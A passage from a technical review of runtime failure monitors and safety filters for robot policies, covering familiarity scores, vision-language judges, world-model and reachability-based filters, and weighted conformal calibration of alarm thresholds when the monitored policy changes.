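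FIPER caught 4% of the failures here, compared with 91% in its own tests. Its two signals did much better separately, so the weakness was in combining them. If the signals had fired independently at the thresholds used in the separate tests, they would have coincided in about 18% of the failures. Requiring both signals works only if they fire together when something is wrong, and here they apparently fired in different rollouts or at different moments. The comparison also put FIPER at a disadvantage, because this policy has no single compact representation of the scene and the team had to average over many small ones. Setting the thresholds from a dozen demonstrations may also have hurt FIPER, since its own tests set them from the policy's successes.

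RAFAIL still depends on the policy for its estimates of importance and progress. The policy learned to estimate both from the same 12 demonstrations, so the estimates may be inaccurate in the unfamiliar states where the monitor relies on them.

### Judging by outcome

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026; not the Foresight team), in *EqC*, object to treating failure detection as novelty detection. An adaptable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, and a human takeover would then only disrupt it. A policy may also fail in a familiar scene because an object slips or the arm blocks the camera's view. They therefore label each rollout by its outcome alone and choose the alarm threshold to match those labels.

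Their score comes from the way the policy forms a plan. It starts with a random plan and improves it in small steps, each of which increases a learned quantity called energy. Training on demonstrations determines how much energy the plan should still have to gain at each stage. Let x_k be the plan after k steps, x̂ the finished plan, D² the squared distance between the random start and x̂, and τ_k the fraction of that distance covered so far. The discrepancy at step k is

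r_k = (E(x̂) − E(x_k)) / D² − C(τ_k),

where E is the energy and C(τ_k) the gain that should remain. The score is the average size of r_k over all the steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above its threshold for several decisions in a row.

This score is still a kind of familiarity score, because it measures whether the planning process follows the pattern learned from demonstrations. Outcome labels change where the threshold goes and what counts as an error in the test, but not what the score measures. With those labels, a high score on an unusual success counts as an error.

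The simulated test covered the standard LIBERO tasks and seven kinds of alteration, such as a moved camera or a reworded instruction. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used 1,203 labelled rollouts, a tenth of the total, to choose the threshold and the number of consecutive decisions. On the remaining rollouts, the monitor caught 77.9% of the failures and flagged 8.5% of the successes. Diff-DAgger, an earlier score, measures how well the policy can remove noise added to its finished plan.

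| Score | Policy | AUROC | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | π0 | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| Diff-DAgger | π0 retrained with EqC | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC | π0 retrained with EqC | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% |

More than half of the AUROC gain came from changing the policy, since the old score also did better on the retrained policy. The new score accounts for the remaining 0.036.

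As in the Foresight tests, pooling easy and hard conditions probably inflates the AUROC. The retrained policy succeeded 94% of the time on the standard tasks but only 39% when the robot started in an unusual position. Predicting failure from the kind of alteration alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73, so EqC must also separate successes from failures within the altered scenes.

Going by the published success rates, roughly 350 of the 1,203 calibration rollouts were failures. Collecting outcome labels on this scale is easy in simulation but would take a long time on a real robot.

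### Asking a vision-language model whether the anomaly matters

FIDeL, the monitor that Rolland and colleagues fitted to demonstrations, raises a provisional alarm based on a familiarity score, then uses a vision-language model to check whether the anomaly is harmless.

FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and describes each patch by a list of features. For every moment t of the task, it stores the average features of each patch across the demonstrations and how much they normally vary. It then compares a new image with each stored moment by optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to match one set of patches to the other:

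score = min over t, γ of Σ γ_pq · cost_t(p, q).

Here cost_t(p, q) is the difference between stored patch p and new patch q, relative to the normal variation, and γ_pq is the share of q matched to p. Every patch must be fully matched. Because a patch can match one elsewhere in the image, an object that has moved slightly adds little to the score. The monitor may therefore overlook a slightly misplaced object when its position matters.

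FIDeL sets a separate threshold for each patch at each moment and flags an image when more than a chosen share of patches exceed their thresholds. It splits the demonstrations reserved for thresholds into two groups, one to estimate the average scores and the other to estimate the margin above them. Xu and colleagues split policy successes in the same way. If the two groups are equal in size, a total of 40 demonstrations leaves 10 for the margin, which is too few to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate.

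The vision-language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, then receives the flagged image, the demonstration image from the closest matching moment, a map of the most suspicious areas and a description of the task. It should dismiss the alarm when a person walks past in the background but keep it when the robot drops the soldering iron.

When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal on the soldering task, the share of normal frames that the familiarity score left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. The filter recovered part of this loss, but it also dismissed a few real failures. With the filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of the failure frames and left 74.8% of the others unflagged, a balanced accuracy of 80.3%.

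The team reports that its complete system was 17 points more accurate than existing methods on its BotFails dataset. The filter is only one part of that system, so it accounts for only part of the gain.

A filter of this kind is another "both" rule, so it can't catch a failure that looks familiar. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, every image may resemble some moment in the demonstrations, and the monitor would never consult the vision-language model. The reference image could also mislead the model if a policy does the steps of a task in a new order, because the image would show a different stage of the task. The tests of FIPER, Sentinel, RAFAIL and EqC don't address this case well, because they mostly created unusual successes by altering objects, cameras or backgrounds, whereas a change of policy can produce new routes in an unchanged scene.

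### How reliable are the judges?

Sentinel and FIDeL both rely on a general vision-language model to recognize failure. Navasardyan and colleagues tested such models in FailBench, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77. GPT-4o, which Sentinel used for the box and chair tasks, averaged 0.69. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, apparently the model in FIDeL's filter, averaged about 0.56.

FailBench gives its models only finished attempts, without a reference image or a map of suspicious areas. Such hints probably help, though perhaps only a little. When Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini first mark the part of the scene that would settle the outcome and then judge only that part, its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. This corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong.

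FailBench includes BotFails, on which the best model scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.63. These figures may be too low, because the benchmark counts a BotFails attempt as failed if any frame contains an anomaly, and some of these anomalies are harmless. A model that correctly ignored a stray object on the table could therefore score lower.

In the worked example, suppose the second signal is a judge that is right 77% of the time about both unfamiliar failures and unusual successes. The monitor then catches 12.3 of the 20 failures and flags 4.6 of the 80 successes. Balanced accuracy is 78%, hardly better than the 77.5% from the familiarity score alone, but the share of alarms that are correct rises from 44% to 73%. A judge that is right less than about 76% of the time lowers balanced accuracy, though it may still be worth having if false alarms do a lot of harm.

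Real judges are rarely equally good at recognizing success and recognizing failure. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the test, and found that it tended to settle doubtful cases in favor of success. A model with this bias would cancel correct alarms if it were used to filter them. In one case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, and the reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer. In another, the robot had dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't help. Wrong answers averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning, and right ones averaged 1,464. The researchers examined only a small share of the errors, all from one model.

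Some specialist models instead mistake successes for failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to analyze robot failures, labeled all 30 failures in one set correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. If used to filter a monitor's alarms, it would let nearly every false alarm through.

Accuracy depended most on what a judge had to see. When the outcome was clear from which object had moved, the best models scored close to perfect, reaching 0.95 on one set. On the teleoperated assembly attempts, the models averaged 0.52 and none scored above 0.60. With only 124 attempts in that set, even 0.60 is barely distinguishable from guessing. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.55, and cropping raised Gemini's score only from 0.567 to 0.591.

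In the worked example, with a judge that is right 60% of the time, the monitor would catch 9.6 failures and flag 8 successes. Balanced accuracy would fall to 69%, well below what the familiarity score achieves without a filter. Four of the benchmark's sources also recorded contact forces or sound, which might show whether a part is properly seated, but the models received only images and instructions.

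## Can a monitor ask a question that does not depend on the policy?

A second signal can correct some of a familiarity score's errors, but the combined monitor still has to predict whether one particular policy will fail, and the correct prediction changes with the policy. In the recursion for the failure probability Q^π, the policy affects only the choice of the next action a′. The next state s′ depends only on the current state and action. If the monitor instead estimates a quantity in which the monitored policy doesn't choose a′, the correct estimate is the same for every policy.

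Researchers have used three kinds of question that do not depend on the policy. The monitor can stop at the next state, s′, and check only whether the world responded to the action as expected. It can assume that a fixed backup controller chooses all later actions, and estimate whether that controller would recover. Or it can assume the best possible later actions, and estimate whether any controller could still avoid failure.

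In each case, only the correct answer is independent of the policy. A trained monitor's error rate still depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states and actions the monitor has to evaluate.

### Did the world respond as expected?

When a gripper closes on a needle and lifts, the needle should rise with it, whether a person or a program gave the command. FoMo-FD, the surgical-robot monitor of Huang and colleagues, checks expectations of this kind. Like logpZO, it uses flow matching, but with a context c of recent frames and commanded actions. In training, the team mixes z, the compressed frame that came next, with random noise x₀,

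x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τz,

and a network F learns to predict z − x₀ from x_τ, τ and c. At run time the monitor starts from the frame that actually came next and follows

dx/dτ = F(x, τ, c)

backwards from τ = 1 to τ = 0. The squared length of the result is the score.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the actions, on the same operator's demonstrations, to find out what the actions contribute. That version can only predict that the scene will develop as it did under the operator, so its predictions depend on the operator's habits. The table shows how many failures the two versions and logpZO, which scores single observations, caught with the wrist camera. The bottom row covers all 320 failures in the test set. On the 80 successes, each of the three monitors raised two or three false alarms.

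| Failure | FoMo-FD | Without actions | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm follows commands inaccurately | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Camera picture freezes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ring slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Ring misaligned with the post | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Shunt misaligned during insertion | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All failures | 95.6% | 83.4% | 61.9% |

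The actions helped most when the arm, the camera or an object didn't respond as it should. They didn't help with misalignment, probably because the policy steers to the wrong place and everything moves as commanded. Nine of the 14 failures that FoMo-FD missed were misalignments. This also helps explain why FoMo-FD did worse on the policy's natural failures than on staged ones. All the misalignments were natural failures, while the staged failures mostly involved interference with the scene or the equipment.

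A policy can therefore fail its task while every transition looks normal. If a robot neatly places the wrong instrument on the tray, a monitor that checks only how the world responds to the robot's actions won't detect the mistake.

The check can also miss a failure already under way, because the abnormal picture becomes part of the context and what follows may be normal given that picture. Huang and colleagues suggest this is one reason FoMo-FD, using the fixed camera, caught only 3 of 20 failures in which the needle started in an unusual place. logpZO caught 19. Raising an alarm when either score was high increased detection with the fixed camera from 46% to 64% of all failures, with no false alarms.

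How the monitor uses its world model matters a lot. Huang and colleagues also tried scoring the spread of the same model's predictions, similar to the cable-handling monitor of Ward and colleagues. With the wrist camera, this caught 4% of the failures. The spread shows how uncertain the model is about what comes next, but it doesn't account for what actually happened. Measuring the distance between the observed frame and a single predicted one caught 20%, with more false alarms, perhaps because it also penalizes normal variation.

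Some dependence on the policy remains even in theory. The next state depends only on the current state and action if the state includes everything relevant, but four camera frames don't show how firmly the gripper holds a needle. A policy that often grips loosely will get different results than the operator does after the same images and commands.

FoMo-FD carried over from the operator to the learned policy, whose successes scored slightly lower than the operator's. But the test included only one type of learned policy, ACT. Foresight, by Zhang and colleagues, also uses a world model that takes actions into account, but it then trains a classifier on rollouts labeled as successes or failures, so its answer depends on the policy again.

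### Could a backup controller still recover?

The most urgent failure for a walking robot is a fall, which a separate balancing controller can sometimes prevent. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. While another policy controls the robot's walking, the monitor estimates whether a fixed balancing policy could still bring the robot to a stable standstill. When recovery becomes doubtful, the balancing policy takes over.

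Let g(x) measure how far state x is from standing upright and still, with g(x) ≤ 0 for a robot that has got there. The monitor estimates

V(x) = E[min g(x_k)], with the minimum over steps k = 0 to 150,

where x₀ = x and the balancing policy chooses every action. The 150 steps last three seconds. A low value means that the robot is likely to recover. If g were simply 0 at a standstill and 1 everywhere else, V would be the probability that the balancing policy fails to get there. This is still one policy's chance of failure, but that policy stays the same when engineers retrain or replace the one that walks. They would need a new monitor only if they changed the balancing policy.

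Training such a monitor requires data from states close to a fall, which the balancing policy rarely reaches from its normal starting positions. Placing the simulated robot directly in unusual poses can make its body parts overlap, which corrupts the simulation. Feng and colleagues therefore trained an exploring policy that disturbs a normal walk and pushes the torso to reach states where the estimate of V is uncertain, while avoiding states that are clearly beyond recovery. They then ran the balancing policy from the new states and trained the monitor on the results. After 30 rounds, the monitor recognized 89% of recoverable states after strong pushes, up from 67%.

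Some states remain unexplored, so a form of random network distillation, in which the second network copies the value estimate, measures the uncertainty σ. The balancing policy takes over if V is above −0.2 or σ is above 0.2. The σ threshold brings back a test of familiarity, now applied to the monitor's own estimate, so a state that is too unfamiliar counts as unrecoverable even if the robot is perfectly stable.

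Feng and colleagues used the same monitor, with the same thresholds, on a healthy walking policy and on one they had degraded with sensor noise and dropouts. The table shows the share of simulated trials that ended in a fall, for different maximum push durations.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
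| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor reduced falls for both policies without any refitting. But in trials without pushes, the degraded policy fell only 35% of the time without the monitor, while the balancing policy took over in 93% of trials with it. More than half of these alarms were therefore false as predictions of a fall. Most were also early by the monitor's own standard, since the robot stayed up after about nine in ten takeovers. The −0.2 threshold is meant to leave this margin, because the backup controller can't use an alarm that comes after recovery has become impossible.

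Both policies walk, and the exploring policy found new states by disturbing a walk. Running or carrying a box could take the robot into states the training didn't cover. Feng and colleagues suggest exploring from several kinds of movement but haven't tested this.

This approach can miss failures because a recoverable state can still end in failure if nobody intervenes. A robot arm that keeps repeating a failed grasp may remain recoverable until its time is almost up, so the monitor would raise no alarm while the task fails. The approach suits balancing because a fall is sudden and standing still is usually an acceptable outcome, whereas in many manipulation tasks a robot that stops safely has still not finished the task.

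### Could any controller still avoid failure?

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, removes the dependence on a particular backup controller. Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure in state s, negative if the robot has already failed, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a. The safety value satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible from state s onward. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. High values mean safety here, whereas they mean danger in the humanoid monitor.

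A car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall and can only brake, by at most 5 m/s², so it needs at least 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 50 metres away, ℓ is 50 and V is 10, because the best driver can stop 10 metres short. If the wall is 30 metres away, ℓ is still positive at 30, but V is −10 and no driver can prevent the crash. V is the same for a careful driver and a reckless one, whereas the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues averages over the actions a particular policy would take.

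The equations for a braking car are well known, but nobody can easily write them down for an open bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn both f and ℓ from recordings. Their latent safety filter uses a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state z and predicts the next one, z′, from the robot's action. A classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed supplies ℓ(z). The team then approximates V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using

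V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)]},

where the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes the repeated calculation settle on a single answer. The training also produces a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest value. At run time, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V stays above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

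In one simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In an example where the red blocks fell, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, but V had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter lowered the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. A safety critic trained in the same world model lowered the share with a fallen block to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that 70% of trials ended in neither success nor failure.

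Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter with three controllers of a real robot arm to keep the arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. The filter corrected a human operator's risky movements, made a weak learned policy safer and did not interfere with a strong one.

A positive V means only that some sequence of actions avoids failure. The deployed policy may not find that sequence, so the safety policy has to be ready to take over. V also covers only the failures that ℓ describes. If ℓ defines failure as knocking over a red block, never touching the green one doesn't count as a failure.

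"Any controller" also includes only controllers that use actions the world model has learned about. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that never turned right, the filter marked states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle.

### What if the world model is wrong?

An error in the opposite direction is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped out of the zone to a safe place, so a filter trained on such predictions learns that driving in is harmless.

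UNISafe trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure. Like the humanoid monitor, the filter checks for familiarity, but it checks the state and action together. This matters because a wrong prediction can look like an ordinary state. In a car test where the training data contained no failures, the ensemble's balanced accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for a score based on how common the predicted state was.

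On a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, the task policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A plain latent filter reduced the failure rate to 30% and UNISafe reduced it to 20%, although the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. With a filter trained only on successful demonstrations, which treated everything unfamiliar as failure, the policy still failed in 28% of trials.

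*Biased Dreams* notes that researchers typically take agreement within an ensemble as evidence that a latent model reflects the real dynamics.

*Biased Dreams* (2026) is about the limits of that inference. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may predict even a familiar transition incorrectly.

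In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), the disagreement within a robot world model's ensemble greatly understated its error. Training the members independently improved this by a factor of two, but 100 steps ahead the predicted ranges still contained the true outcome only 15% of the time, rather than the 68% they should have. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a driving model's predictions lost track of obstacles, and ensemble disagreement identified the obstacles with an AUROC of 0.52, no better than chance.

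*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested what such errors do to safety filters. The study trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times faster. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside the zone as outside, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. The plain latent filter and ACoFi did too. ACoFi adjusts its threshold by checking whether the filter's safety values are consistent with one another, but values learned from the same wrong model can be consistent and still wrong.

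Cao and Bansal's own filter checks the world's response and uses the result to correct the safety value. At each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new camera image. Recent distances determine a radius q, and the filter replaces V at the next predicted state ẑ with the lowest value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z within distance q of ẑ.

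The radius tends to grow, up to a fixed limit, after an error larger than q. It shrinks when predictions are accurate, and the filter then interferes less. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the safety policy steered the car away in time.

They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures still under these changes, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

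Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real robot arm in 480 runs that replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were delayed, the filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. The replays followed fixed commands, so they don't show how a policy would react to being interrupted.

The filter's formal guarantee is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings from the simulated arm test, the bound for a 100-step attempt allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps.

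A single distance over the whole latent state can also be small when the error that matters is large. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined three versions of a world model for a simulated running robot. The predicted overall change after an action closely matched the real one. But the part of the predicted change that represented running speed pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to the real one and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The speed predictions were worse than assuming the action had no effect.

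Engineers could also estimate a new policy's own chance of failure without using a robot, by running the policy inside a sufficiently accurate world model. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for this purpose. It used pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate dropped from one scene to the other in the reference simulator. On the two-armed RoboTwin tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change, so a policy tested this way could look much more robust than it is.

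### The policy still affects the error rate

A filter can't use information that its world model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a ball that has to roll through a simulated maze containing a movable block. The backup controller brakes the ball, and an action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the filter accepts about 2% of dangerous actions.

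The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. A filter using the world model's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the latent state did not encode it. The filter still met its overall target, accepting 1.8% of dangerous actions, but it accepted 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block.

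A separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, reduced the 15.3% to 2.9%. It also cut the share of safe actions that the filter refused from 30% to 16%. With the original latent state, the filter stopped the ball so often that the ball reached 39% of its reachable goals, compared with 72% both with the separate encoder and with no filter.

Whether braking can still prevent a collision doesn't depend on which policy proposed the action, but the filter's error rate does. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the threshold on random actions, and they leave it to future work to extend the bound to a planner's actions. If half of a policy's dangerous proposals involved the block, and the filter accepted those at the same 15.3% rate, it would accept at least 7.6% of all dangerous proposals, almost four times the target.

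## Can the alarm threshold be corrected for the new policy?

An alarm threshold set on one source of data, like the maze filter's, may be wrong for a new policy. Weighting the old calibration scores to match what the new policy would have produced can correct the threshold, and the right weights restore the guaranteed error rate. For robots, those weights are hard to find, and collecting about 20 new successful runs is often easier.

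### How a new policy breaks the bound

Conformal calibration requires the next successful run's score to be equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scores. A new policy changes the distribution of scores, so some ranks become more likely than others. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that this happens at every policy update. Robot monitors depend on the same condition, and *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that deployment often violates it.

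Suppose an engineer accepts a 20% false alarm rate and has 19 successful runs from the source policy. In 15 of them, the robot completes the task directly, with scores below 3. In the other four, it misses, tries again and succeeds, with scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the 16th lowest score (20 × 0.8 = 16), which is 3, so the alarm goes off when a score is above 3.

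The deployed policy needs a retry in half of its successes. If its retries score like the four recorded ones, three out of four exceed the threshold, and the false alarm rate is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The rate has changed only because the share of successes that include a retry has changed; successes with and without a retry still score as they did before.

### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace the count of calibration scores with a weighted count. Each score's weight is the ratio of how common its kind of case is in the new data to how common it was in the old. Direct successes fall from 15 in 19 to one in two, so each gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.79 = 0.63. Retries rise from 4 in 19 to one in two, so each gets 0.50 / 0.21 = 2.38. The threshold is the lowest score q for which

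(total weight of scores up to q) ≥ (1 − α)(total weight of all scores + w_new),

where α is the target and w_new is the weight of the rollout being monitored. The rule treats that rollout's unknown score as infinitely high, so its weight appears only on the right. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

The table shows the result for each possible threshold. The last column is based on ten hypothetical failures with scores of 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10.

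| Threshold | Weight of scores up to it | Deployed policy's successes flagged | Failures caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.9 | 37.5% | 9 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 25% | 8 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 6 | 19.0 | 0% | 5 |

For a direct rollout, the required weight is 0.8 × (19 + 0.63) = 15.7, so the threshold is 5. For a retry, it is 0.8 × (19 + 2.38) = 17.1, so the threshold is 6. An engineer who wants one threshold for both can use 6.

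The false alarm rate is now within its target, but the monitor misses failures that score between 3 and the new threshold. Balanced accuracy hardly changes with the threshold. It is 76% at 3, 74% at 5 and 75% at 6. Weighting can't improve how well the score distinguishes retries from failures.

Uneven weights also make the calibration data less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 12.6, so the 19 successes provide about as much information as 13 unweighted ones. With a 5% target, a rollout with a retry would require a weight of 20.3, more than the 19 available, so the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would never raise an alarm on that rollout. Avoiding this would take about 46 source successes instead of the usual 19.

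Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. They predicted a range for each measurement, aiming to include the true value 90% of the time, and resampled the test data to favour certain conditions. Without weighting, the ranges then included the true value only 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this share, called coverage, to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. For a failure monitor, coverage is the share of successes that raise no alarm, so at 90% coverage, 10% of successes raise a false alarm.

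*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds how far a single weighted calibration set can miss its target. If no weight exceeds 4, one of the bounds requires at least 1,100 calibration scores to certify a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, and few robot teams have that many successful rollouts of one task. Another, sharper bound requires fewer scores when only a rare kind of case has a large weight.

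### Where do the weights come from?

In the worked example, the weights depend on one fact about each rollout. In general they depend on where the robot goes and what it does there. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, derive them for a single step. Let d₀(s) be how often the source policy is in state s, π₀(a | s) the probability that it then takes action a, and K(y | s, a) the probability that y is what the robot observes next. The source policy produces the combination s, a, y with probability

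d₀(s) · π₀(a | s) · K(y | s, a).

The deployed policy has its own d₁ and π₁ but the same K, because the physics doesn't depend on who chose the action. Dividing one probability by the other cancels K and leaves the weight:

w(s, a) = [d₁(s) / d₀(s)] · [π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s)].

The first factor is the state-occupancy ratio, and the second is the action-probability ratio. If the deployed policy is in a certain state six times as often as the source policy, and is twice as likely to close the gripper when it is there, that state-action pair gets a weight of 12.

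For two learned policies, an engineer can sometimes calculate the action probabilities. Nobody can do so for a human operator, and the state occupancies are unknown in either case. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Pool equal numbers of state–action pairs from both policies, and let h be the classifier's estimated probability that a given pair came from the deployed policy. The weight is then

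w = h / (1 − h).

If we pool equal numbers of successes from the two policies in the worked example, 70% of the retries come from the deployed policy, and 0.70 / 0.30 is close to the earlier weight of about 2.4. The classifier is trained only on which policy produced each pair, so it can learn the weights before anyone has labelled an outcome.

The method fails if the classifier can separate the datasets perfectly. All source data then get weights near zero because nothing in them resembles what the deployed policy does, and reweighting cannot supply scores for states that the source policy never reached. This could easily happen when one policy is a human operator and the other is learned.

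The weights can have large errors even when the separation is not perfect. If the true value of h is 0.98, the weight should be 49, but an estimate of 0.99 makes it 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that small errors in a classifier's probabilities can produce arbitrarily large errors in the weights where source data are scarce. In the wing-noise test, one type of classifier estimated h as exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

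Camera images make the likelihood ratio harder to estimate because they contain so many details that could distinguish the two policies. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the ratio and reports better results than existing methods on high-dimensional data. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a simpler method when a low-dimensional cause explains the whole change. The weights can then depend on that cause alone, as they depend on retries in the worked example. But if the deployed policy's retries are also jerkier than the source policy's and score higher as a result, weights based on retries won't correct for that.

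### A test on robot data

Mittal and Gupta tested weighted calibration on 192 single-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real Franka robot arm picking, pushing and folding. They used an existing world model, unchanged, to predict a compressed version of the next camera image from two recent frames and the robot's actions, and took the prediction error as the score.

They simulated a second policy instead of running one. They ranked the 192 transitions by how far the arm moved, then drew a source sample that favoured small movements and a target sample that favoured large ones. The model made larger errors on large movements (a correlation of 0.80), so a threshold set on the source sample was bound to be too low for the target sample. For each strength of shift between the samples, they drew 500 transitions for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and repeated this 50 times.

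The table shows coverage for a 90% target. Total variation is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions, so 0% means they are identical and 100% means they don't overlap.

| Total variation between source and target | Unweighted | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size (unclipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
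| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, an alarm at the unweighted threshold would have gone off on 45% of these transitions instead of the intended 10%. The estimated weights lowered this to 9%, about the same as with the exact weights, but the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73.

Engineers often clip large weights to stop a few scores from dominating. With a limit of 5, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but coverage dropped to 83.8%. The true weights went up to 20, so the clipped weights matched a policy that made fewer large movements than the target policy.

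A bound in the paper accounts for this damage. Let Q be the distribution that the deployed policy produces and Q̂ the one that the estimated weights imply. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where TV is the total variation. Without clipping, TV was 0.9% under the strongest shift, which guarantees 89.1% coverage. Clipping raised TV to 18.7%, so the guarantee fell to 71.3%. Pournaderi shows that clipping can be made safe by calculating the error it introduces and tightening the target to match, which gives back some of the benefit.

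The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works, but under conditions much easier than a real change of policy. Calibration and test data came from the same 192 transitions, so the target sample contained no new states. The classifier's only input was the movement rank used to create the shift, and its formula could represent the true weights exactly. When a learned policy takes over from an operator, it brings new states, and nobody knows in advance which feature matters. Mittal and Gupta list the controlled shift and the restriction to single steps among their limitations.

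### From one step to a whole attempt

The restriction to single steps matters more for failure monitors. K cancels, but the chance of eventual success doesn't, because it depends on the policy's later actions.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends weighted calibration to the total reward of an attempt and shows that the weight then has to depend on the outcome as well as the starting state. When the outcome is success or failure, the weight of a failure from state s is V₁(s) / V₀(s), the deployed policy's chance of failing from s divided by the source policy's. In the missed-grasp example this is 80% / 10% = 8. An engineer who knew these weights would already know the deployed policy's chance of failure, which is what the monitor was supposed to estimate.

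A false alarm threshold seems to avoid the problem, since it needs only successes. But the classifier needs no outcome labels only if it learns from all rollouts, including failures, and the mix of states among successes can differ from the mix among all rollouts. The correct weight for successes is proportional to

w(s) · [1 − V₁(s)] / [1 − V₀(s)],

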